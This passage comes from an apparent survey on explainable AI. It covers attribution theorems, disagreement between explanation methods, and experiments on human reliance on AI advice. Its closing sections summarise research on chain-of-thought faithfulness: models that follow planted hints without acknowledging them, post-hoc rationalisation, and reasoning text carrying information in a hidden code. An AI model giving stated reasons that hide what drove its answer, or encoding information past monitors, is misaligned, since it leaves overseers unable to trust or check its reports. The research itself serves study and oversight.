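Attributions can also mislead people who ask only about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether people can use an attribution to work out how a model behaves when a feature changes. Its theorem covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and a reference score, and linear if, roughly, its attributions for a sum of models are the sums of the attributions for each model.

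The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich. A model in the class must be able to behave in one way near the input and compensate for it elsewhere, which neural networks can easily do. Two imaginary credit models show why this matters. In both, utilisation has its own effect on the log-odds of default, separate from all the other features, and the effect changes steadily between the points below:

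| Utilisation | Effect in model A | Effect in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 80% (applicant) | 2 | 2 |

SHAP and integrated gradients give utilisation a share of 2 in both models, because only the two ends of the range affect the total. If the applicant cuts their utilisation to 50%, the log-odds fall by 1 in model A and rise by 1 in model B. Nobody could tell from the share of 2 which would happen.

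Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any rule that turns attributions into a yes-or-no answer about how the model behaves near the input, the worst-case success rate when the true answer is "yes" and the worst-case success rate when it is "no" add up to at most 100%. A coin toss already achieves that total, with 50% for each. The result covers two common uses of attribution: deciding which way to change a feature to get a better outcome, and finding out whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore.

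The theorem does not apply in some cases. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so its behaviour elsewhere cannot offset its behaviour near the input. The gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes. Users can also test the changes that interest them by running the model repeatedly, and a single run at 50% utilisation would distinguish model A from model B.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models that lenders typically build. A lender could, for example, require that higher utilisation never lowers the predicted risk, which would rule out model B. But that requirement would guarantee that paying down debt never raises the predicted risk, so nobody would need the attribution to learn this.

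### When explanations disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) examines how often explanation methods contradict each other and what people do about it. The study began with interviews with 25 data scientists from three American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. When comparing results, the data scientists looked mainly at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable.

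Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement and applied them to six explanation methods and four datasets. One dataset covered 4,937 criminal defendants, each described by seven features. A neural network learned to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, had rated a defendant as high-risk. In 14 of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

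Agreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods rated large patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which rate pixels.

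Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients agreed well with "gradient times input", which multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Agreement between the two pairs was much weaker. The same pattern would appear in a simple points system where inquiries carry the largest weight but an applicant has none. The gradient would rank inquiries first, because one more would do the most harm. Gradient times input would give them zero, because they added nothing to this applicant's score.

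Krishna and colleagues then showed five pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 12 of whom had taken part in the interviews. In 68% of responses, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure does not measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers had deliberately chosen pairs that differed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option and gradient times input in only 7.0% of the cases where that was an option.

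The reasons participants gave had little to do with the question each method answers. About a third of the reasons cited a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third cited a better match with intuition, which tests plausibility. Of the fourteen participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using their favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The samples are small, but all the participants had experience with machine learning, so less specialised users would probably not do better.

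Companies can exploit the disagreement too. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) finds high levels of disagreement between methods for generating counterfactuals, and warns that a malicious user could choose among the results to include or leave out particular features. For example, a lender that didn't want to mention an applicant's postcode could look for a correct counterfactual without it.

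Explanations can also differ because the models differ. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider two strongly correlated features, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. If a lender retrains its model on the same data with a different random starting point, their order of importance can reverse. Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can match every such model, stay the same after retraining and put all the features in order, because if two equally good models rank the features in opposite orders, a ranking that matches both has to change. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

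Their remedy is to average the attributions over at least 25 models and report a tie when neither feature is clearly ahead. This suits a researcher who wants to know whether income or the debt ratio is generally more useful for predicting default. It suits a declined applicant less well, because only one of those models scored the application. The feature ranking for that model is still correct, even if another model would have produced a different one.

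### Facts about the model and facts about the world

A defender of attribution can reply that it is meant to describe the model, not the world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) makes the distinction this reply needs, between features that influence a model's decisions and features that are statistically related to the target. A suppressor belongs only to the first group, so a method for identifying influence is right to include it.

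This reply works for a lender's letter, because if a suppressor raised an applicant's score, a letter that left it out would give an incomplete account of the calculation. It does not work for the doctor in the LIME paper, who compares the highlighted symptoms with medical knowledge and so assumes that they are related to the disease. It also does not answer Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem concerns the model's own behaviour.

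The statistical association property also has a weakness, because it considers each feature separately. Gjølbye and colleagues give an example in which the target is positive if two hidden signals have the same sign and negative otherwise. One feature contains the first signal plus some noise, another contains the second signal minus the same noise, and a third contains only the noise. None of the three is associated with the target on its own, because each signal is equally likely to match or oppose the other. A method with the property would therefore have to assign zero importance to all three, although the first two contain the signals that determine the target. The property works for the two linear examples, but it is too strict for models that rely on interactions between features.

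Another reply is that people can draw valid conclusions if they know enough about causes. A doctor who knows that blood pressure rises with age will understand why the model uses age. But advice on how to change an outcome needs more. Haufe and colleagues cite work by Karimi and colleagues showing that recommending the right actions generally requires complete knowledge of how the variables cause one another. People rarely have this knowledge in practice and cannot recover it from ordinary records alone. Karimi and colleagues also developed methods that work with partial knowledge under extra assumptions.

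It is often easier to ask a narrower question and, as Krishnan argues, answer it directly. A scientist who wants to know whether a disease is more common in older people can count cases by age, without any model. Bilodeau and colleagues find that for a defined task, simple repeated runs of the model can do better than many complex attribution methods. Haufe and colleagues want developers to start from such questions and design each method for a stated purpose.

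Some researchers have tried to repair attribution itself. PatternLocal, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues propose, starts with the weighted sum of features that a method such as LIME fits around one input. It then takes training cases similar to that input and calculates how each feature varies together with the weighted sum. In the linear example with correlated noise, the covariance of X₂ with the output is

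c·s₁·s₂ − (c·s₁/s₂)·s₂² = 0,

so the suppressor correctly gets no importance. In the example with two hidden signals, PatternLocal gives zero to the noise feature alone.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which they knew which pixels were informative. PatternLocal did best when the answer depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise, it beat the other explanation methods but did no better than two simple edge detectors, which do not use the model. The edge detectors lost this advantage on brain scans with artificial lesions, where the backgrounds were more complex.

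These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would work in practice. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned the settings of every method by comparing its output with the known answers, which nobody has for real patients or borrowers. PatternLocal also needs many training cases similar to the input, and an outsider who can only query the model has none. Gjølbye and colleagues advise treating its maps as "suggestive rather than definitive".

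PatternLocal also loses some information about the model. In the blood pressure example, it would ideally give age no importance, even though changing the age in the file would change the prediction. Leaving out age is useful to a researcher looking for signs of the disease, but a lender that used the same method to write its letters could omit a feature that had changed the applicant's score.

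## Measuring whether explanations help people

Only an experiment with people can show whether an explanation helps them, even if calculations have shown that it matches the model. Researchers have used at least four definitions of success. Suppose a loan officer sees a model's prediction with an explanation. The explanation might help the officer predict the model's output for the next file, which is a test of what Lipton calls simulatability. It might instead help the officer spot the model's mistakes, rely on the model when it is right and not when it is wrong, or make better lending decisions. An explanation can succeed by one definition and fail by another. For example, an officer who can predict every output may still accept the wrong ones.

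*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests by how closely they resemble real use. In *application-grounded* evaluation, the intended users do their real task. For example, loan officers would decide on applications with and without explanations, and researchers would compare the results. Such tests provide the strongest evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive. In lending, the evidence is also incomplete because nobody learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

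*Human-grounded* evaluation uses simpler tasks, often with laypeople. In *forward simulation*, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the output and say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. These tests can show that people understand an explanation, but not that they make better decisions with it. *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal property, such as the number of rules or the faithfulness of an attribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments have shown that the property matters to people.

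Counterfactual simulation is a suitable way to test explanations for declined applicants, who do not use the model to make decisions. A lender could show people the letter that names the delinquency and the recent inquiries, ask what the applicant should change, and run the model on the application with those changes. Most people would presumably say "clear up both", which would not be enough for approval. Most published experiments, however, study people who receive advice from an AI system and then make the decision themselves.

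### Predicting the model and catching its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four online experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, some had a model with two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) and others had one with eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its output. The researchers chose flats that the two models priced almost identically, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

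In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, which is the test of simulatability. Those who saw eight weights were the worst. But the people who saw two weights followed the model's prices no more closely than those who used the eight-feature model with hidden weights, even though copying the model would have made their estimates for ordinary flats more accurate.

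The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the flat had. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. People who could see the model's weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to a tenth.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, with 800 people, it returned, but only among participants who received no warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning contained nothing about the model, so the result supports the researchers' view that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself.

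This is evidence against showing weights by default to laypeople who are busy with something else, but not against using visible weights to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the trap by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price, which would have been harder with a neural network.

The third experiment also used *weight of advice*, a common measure of reliance:

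Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $900,000, sees a model price of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The measure shows how far people moved towards the advice but not whether they should have.

### Two rates of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures that take correctness into account. Participants decide, see the AI's advice, and decide again. The researchers exclude all cases where the first decision matched the advice, because those cases do not show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

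Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

*Under-reliance* is keeping a wrong answer despite right advice, and *over-reliance* is giving up a right answer for wrong advice. Here is an example with 140 disagreements:

| First decision and advice | Cases | Person switches | Person holds firm | Rate |
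|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 100 | 80 | 20 (under-reliance) | AI reliance: 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 40 | 30 (over-reliance) | 10 | Self-reliance: 10/40 = 0.25 |

The person ends up right in 90 of the 140 cases, compared with 40 without advice and 100 if they had always followed the AI. The advice helped, but the person's own judgement made the result worse than the AI's alone. The person beats the AI only if the right answers they keep (10 here) outnumber the corrections they refuse (20). Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the combination does better than both the person and the AI alone, so this person's reliance is not appropriate by their definition.

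Suppose an explanation only makes the person more compliant, so that AI reliance rises to 0.95 and self-reliance falls to 0.10. The number of right answers rises from 90 to 99. A researcher who measured only accuracy would report a success, although the person now accepts 36 of the 40 wrong recommendations. If the two kinds of disagreement were equally common, the same shift would not change accuracy, because the gain in one rate would cancel the loss in the other. An explanation that only makes people more compliant can therefore look useful in an experiment with a highly accurate AI.

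In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They picked the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. For one group, LIME highlighted the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.87% in this group and 29.59% in the group without highlights, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.45% with highlights and 71.87% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the highlights seem to have reduced under-reliance without clearly increasing over-reliance. People with highlights still had a final accuracy of only 56.30%, not significantly better than that of their first decisions.

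Other experiments have found a trade-off between correct reliance on the AI and correct self-reliance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to rely on right advice more than feature-based explanations did, but produced less correct self-reliance than no explanation. *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)* reports the reverse from an image task with 126 people, where explanations shown with confidence scores raised correct self-reliance but lowered correct reliance on the AI. Researchers also use competing measures of reliance, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds little work on which are valid across fields.

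### Whether explanations improve decisions

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI gave them explanations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI alone would usually have done better than people using it. In one study of fake reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Because the AI was more accurate than the people, anything that made them follow it more often would have looked like an improvement.

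Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its *confidence*, an estimate of how likely the recommendation was to be right. Other groups also saw explanations, which were highlighted words or, for the logic questions, short written arguments.

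On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone 84%. People working with the AI scored 89% when they saw its confidence scores and 88% when they also saw explanations. On all three tasks, people and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations never produced a significant gain. Reasons for the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was wrong. On the reviews, highlights chosen by a human expert did no better than automatic ones.

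A later meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found much the same across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as *Hedges' g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). Neither showing the AI's explanation nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either comparison.

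Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task. With its help, people improved from 81% to 90% at identifying birds. At spotting fake hotel reviews they improved from 55% to 69%, which was still below the AI's own accuracy. People who know a task well are probably also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

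### Why trust and satisfaction mislead

Asking people whether they like or trust an explanation is much easier than measuring their decisions. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the answers to such questions are a reliable substitute for measuring decisions. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, along with a simulated AI's judgements of whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

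In the first experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's decision, a form of forward simulation. They did equally well with both kinds of explanation (64%), but trusted the examples more, and 62% preferred them. In the second, 102 people judged the meals themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. Of those who saw both kinds of explanation, 63% preferred the ingredient lists, and the group also trusted the lists more. Yet when the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with lists. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

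They think the reversal is due to effort, because people who must predict the AI's decision have to study the explanation, while people making their own decision can skip it and accept the advice. A lender that tested its explanations by asking loan officers to predict the model's scores could therefore choose the wrong design, and a satisfaction survey would not correct the mistake.

The explanations did help somewhat, raising accuracy from 68% with the AI's recommendation alone to 74%. But Buçinca and colleagues did not show people confidence scores, which Bansal and colleagues found to be as helpful as explanations.

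Satisfaction was also a poor guide to accuracy in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw expert-written explanations found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Trust mainly predicts whether people agree with the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they trusted the AI and intended to rely on it followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425). They also used its explanations more, whereas people who used the underlying evidence reported less reliance on the AI. High trust is good only if the advice is reliable, and a trust questionnaire does not measure that.

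### Explanations from language models

Most of these experiments used highlighted words, examples or weights. Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which may be more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, when the greater danger is that the user will ignore good advice.

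*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, found small benefits from written explanations. They raised appropriate reliance, which counts both following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it split its advice into parts. But people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%). The explanations appear to have made people somewhat more willing to follow advice in general, which raises appropriate reliance if the advice is usually right.

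Evidence from meta-analyses has become more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in 2024, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

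This result differs from the earlier one, but it does not show that explanations caused the gain. The studies with explanations may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested. If the AI performs better than the person, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow it would also produce a gain over people alone. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, who make up the samples in many of these experiments, benefited less from AI than other participants. That is one reason to expect larger gains among professional users, but the analysis did not test whether explanations in particular help professionals more.

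### Biases in reading explanations

The authors of standards know that people can misread explanations. Annex C of the March 2025 draft of TS 6254, from ISO/IEC, lists four concerns under human cognitive biases: confirmation bias, over-interpretation, "abhor a vacuum" and misinterpretation. It lists excessive persuasion and information overload separately. The annex is informative, so it sets no requirements. Research on explanations offers a plausible example of each:

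| Concern | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | People look for support for what they already believe | A participant judged a cake to be fatty, then took the AI's similar pictures as agreement (Buçinca and colleagues) |
| Over-interpretation | People infer more than the explanation supports | Another reasoned that an AI able to recognise a steak must know how much fat it contains (Buçinca and colleagues) |
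| Abhor a vacuum | People fill gaps with guesses | People who could not see the price model's weights seem to have assumed that it allowed for odd layouts (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |
| Misinterpretation | People draw the wrong conclusion | People cannot tell whether a strange explanation comes from a bad model or a bad explanation method (Dembinsky and colleagues) |
| Excessive persuasion | Good-sounding reasons win agreement with bad advice | Reasons made people more likely to accept wrong answers (Bansal and colleagues) |
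| Information overload | Detail hides what matters | People who saw eight weights were the worst at predicting the model (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues) |

A bias is not always harmful. People who wrongly assumed that the model allowed for odd layouts expected it to give a lower price for the flat with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these low guesses helped them resist the model's inflated figure.

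Some of the biases also need different remedies. A shorter explanation may reduce overload but leave more gaps for people to fill. Asking people for their own judgement first prevents them from just adopting the AI's answer, but it gives them a belief they may then try to confirm. In the studies so far, the benefit seems to outweigh this risk. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the system's recommendation.

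### When explanations do help

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely make a human-AI team perform better than both the person and the AI working alone, because they rarely help the person verify the AI's answer. On this account, an explanation is useful if it makes checking the answer less work than solving the problem from scratch. Suppose a lender's system flags an application because the stated income differs from the payslip, and points to the relevant line. The loan officer can check that in seconds. If the system instead reports that a delinquency added 3 to the log-odds, the officer can confirm the delinquency but cannot tell from the file whether 3 is the right amount.

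The meals experiment fits this account fairly well. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the four example pictures made the mistake visible at a glance. An ingredient list can also expose errors, for example when it includes bacon and the plate has none, but people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with lists. For a checkable explanation to help, people also have to make the effort to check it.

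People may also need to learn how reliable the AI is. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.3), although this estimate rests on 24 results and its range of uncertainty includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

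None of those studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, so something else may account for the pattern. Feedback is not sufficient, because Bansal and colleagues told participants after each case whether they were right, and explanations still helped no more than confidence scores alone. Learning from feedback is also hard in lending, because the outcome of an approved loan may take years to appear.

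Skill at the task probably helps as well. On the book reviews, most people could already answer the questions that the AI got wrong. Showing them reasons for the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when that answer was wrong, which didn't happen on the other two tasks. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants saw obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. An experienced loan officer might also rely on the AI less after seeing a reason that made no sense, but a new one might defer to it.

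Another approach is to give reasons for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tested a design that explained only the AI's first choice when its confidence was high, and its top two choices when its confidence was low. People became less likely to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, which is desirable. Their accuracy did not rise significantly, perhaps because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find the right one.

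A lender could combine several of these measures. Officers would record their own view first, see a warning on unusual files, and get reasons for and against approval when an applicant is close to the cut-off. The lender could test the design on old loans with known outcomes, including some the model got wrong, and report the two reliance rates separately. An overall accuracy figure could hide a rise in over-reliance, as it did in the example with 140 disagreements.

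## When a stated reason is not the reason that operated

Loan officers and chatbots can usually give a reason for turning down an applicant, but even a good reason may have had no effect on the decision. The March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC TS 6254 defines a *rationale* as information, or an analysis of it, on which the system based its decision. It defines a *justification* as information sufficient for choosing the decision, whether or not it affected the process that chose it.

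The draft counts either one as an explanation once someone has expressed it in terms humans can understand. A reason that played no part in a decision can therefore qualify as an explanation of it. This fits badly with another passage, where ISO/IEC list "ensuring that a decision was taken for the right reasons" among the aims of explainability. A justification cannot serve that aim, because it shows only that good reasons were available.

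Sometimes a justification is enough. If a mathematician guesses a theorem and proves it a year later, nobody needs to know what prompted the guess. But an applicant who suspects discrimination is asking for the rationale, meaning the reason that actually led to the decision, and a sound justification does not provide that.

### An officer, a classifier and a language model

Three ways of deciding on a loan show how a justification can stand in for a rationale:

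| What decides | What writes the reason | A reason that is only a justification | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loan officer | The same officer | The officer distrusts the applicant's neighbourhood but cites a delinquency | Compare the officer's decisions on similar files from other neighbourhoods |
| A credit network | A separate text generator | The letter cites low income, which the network never receives | Read the list of the network's features |
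| A language model | The same model | The text cites a delinquency, but the answer follows a remark in the prompt that the bank expects a refusal | Delete the remark and run the model again |

The officer's reason may be true, relevant and sufficient under the bank's policy. Nobody could find fault with it by reading this one file.

The text generator has the file and the decision but no access to the network. For the declined loan, it could write at least two sound letters, one citing delinquency and recent inquiries and another citing a short history and high utilisation. Either pair of factors would have led to a denial on its own. All four raised the score, so either letter would happen to give part of the rationale, even though the generator would have based it on what usually counts against borrowers.

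The letter about low income is a harder case because the ISO/IEC draft does not specify whose criteria decide what is sufficient. If the bank's policy allows refusal for low income, that reason is sufficient by the bank's criteria but not by the network's. The letter might therefore count as an explanation under a literal reading of the ISO/IEC definition, but it would fail the accuracy principle that Phillips and colleagues proposed at NIST.

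In a language model, the same network produces the decision and the stated reason. Many language models write a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate reasoning steps, before they answer. The model uses its earlier text as input for each new word, so these steps can affect the answer. A chain of thought is therefore a better candidate for a rationale than a letter from a separate generator. However, the answer can also depend on anything else in the prompt and on calculations inside the network that never appear as text.

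### What people report about their own choices

People make sincere mistakes about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

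Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice by applying a general theory of what causes such choices, much as an outsider would. They supported this with studies in which observers given only a description of the situation offered the same reasons as the people in it. They also accepted that people correctly report the real influence when it is noticeable and seems a plausible cause. The stockings experiment does not quite prove that the stated reasons had no effect on the choice, since a shopper might work from left to right and feel that each pair was a little softer than the last.

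In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of these switches. When they didn't notice, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, and some named a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had and that therefore could not have been why they chose the other one.

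This effect, *choice blindness*, shows that people can produce a convincing reason without consulting the process that led to the choice, so a loan officer's written reason deserves some doubt even if the officer is honest. The photograph-swapping experiments do not measure how often people produce such reasons in ordinary life.

### Providers with a stake in the answer

Unlike the people choosing stockings, a lender may gain from giving a wrong reason. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings in which people ask for explanations. In a *cooperative* setting, such as debugging, everyone wants the most useful explanation. In an *adversarial* setting, such as a refused loan, the applicant wants grounds to contest the decision, while the lender wants a decision that nobody can contest.

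Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can protect itself without inventing a reason, because there is generally no single true reason for a complicated model's output, only different ways of summarising how the output depends on the input. Whoever provides the explanation can choose the method, its settings and the reference data. On a public set of German credit records with 20 features, a common type of model yielded more than 100 counterfactuals for each person. A bank could pick the one that raises the fewest questions and still be telling the truth.

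An outside examiner would find this choice hard to detect. Using a set of breast cancer records, Bordt and colleagues compared Shapley-based explanations of a classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. The two sets of explanations were hard to tell apart, so someone who sees only an explanation may be unable to tell whether the model has learned anything.

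They also question the comparison with human experts, whom people come to trust over many exchanges. An expert who keeps giving wrong explanations loses that trust. An applicant who receives one letter from a bank and never deals with it again can't put the same pressure on the bank to explain itself correctly.

A regulator could remove part of the bank's discretion by fixing the explanation method and the reference profile in advance, but the bank would still choose the model. On a set of diabetes records, two models gave the same prediction 94% of the time, yet their explanations differed for a person who received the same prediction from both. A bank with two equally accurate models could pick the one with the more convenient explanations. However, a regulator can still prove a reason false if it refers to a feature that the model never receives.

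### Planted hints

The main experiments on language models resemble the stockings experiment. Researchers add something to the prompt that they know will affect the answer, then look for any mention of it in the chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and traces it to a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by Turpin and colleagues. In one version, the researchers reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models often picked that position for the new question too, even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning supported the wrong answer on other grounds, with no mention of the ordering.

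In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic extended the test to *reasoning models*, which companies train to write long chains of thought. The researchers ask a question without a hint, then ask it again with one, such as a note that the answer is C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the hint, because those are the cases in which the hint demonstrably mattered. The disclosure rate is the share of these cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint:

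Disclosure rate = switches with the hint acknowledged / all switches to the hinted answer

If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in five of those 20, the acknowledgement rate is 25%, ignoring the 80 answers that did not change. According to Barez and colleagues, the rate was about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention the cues that influenced their answers significantly more often than other models do. It suggests that training with rule-based rewards encourages this, though the companies have not published enough about their methods for outsiders to be sure.

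*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a larger version of this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% for hints that appealed to a user's opinion.

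Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had reported for it. The gap probably reflects differences in the test more than in the model. Another program usually judges whether a response acknowledges the hint, and *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that the measured rate depends on which program is used. Percentages from different studies are therefore a poor basis for comparing models.

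### What counts as unfaithful

A chain of thought can misrepresent how a model reached its answer in ways other than failing to mention a hint. Barez and colleagues set four criteria, and the right-hand column shows how a model might violate each one when finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The correct steps are to find the third side, 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm.

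| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the answer | Someone replaces the 13 with another number, and the model still answers 30 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the written steps | The prompt includes the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model copies 32 as its answer |
| Completeness | The text includes every critical cause | The text does not mention that line |
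| Soundness | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | The text gives the third side as 16, then uses 13 without a correction |

Soundness seems out of place here, because if a model reaches its answer by a bad argument, a faithful account should reproduce that argument. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they also call the four criteria jointly necessary. The change from 16 to 13 is better seen as a sign of incompleteness, since the text omits the calculation that corrected the mistake.

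Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, sort the failures of chain-of-thought explanations by mechanism and pair each with a test. In *post-hoc rationalisation*, the network settles on an answer and then generates steps that lead to it, which planted hints can reveal. In *scaffolding*, the network needs the extra computation that comes with writing more words, but the words do not describe that computation. Testers look for this by altering or removing steps and checking whether the answers get worse. The text may also carry information in a hidden code, such as the choice between synonyms. If a paraphrase with the same meaning lowers the model's performance, the model was relying partly on the exact wording.

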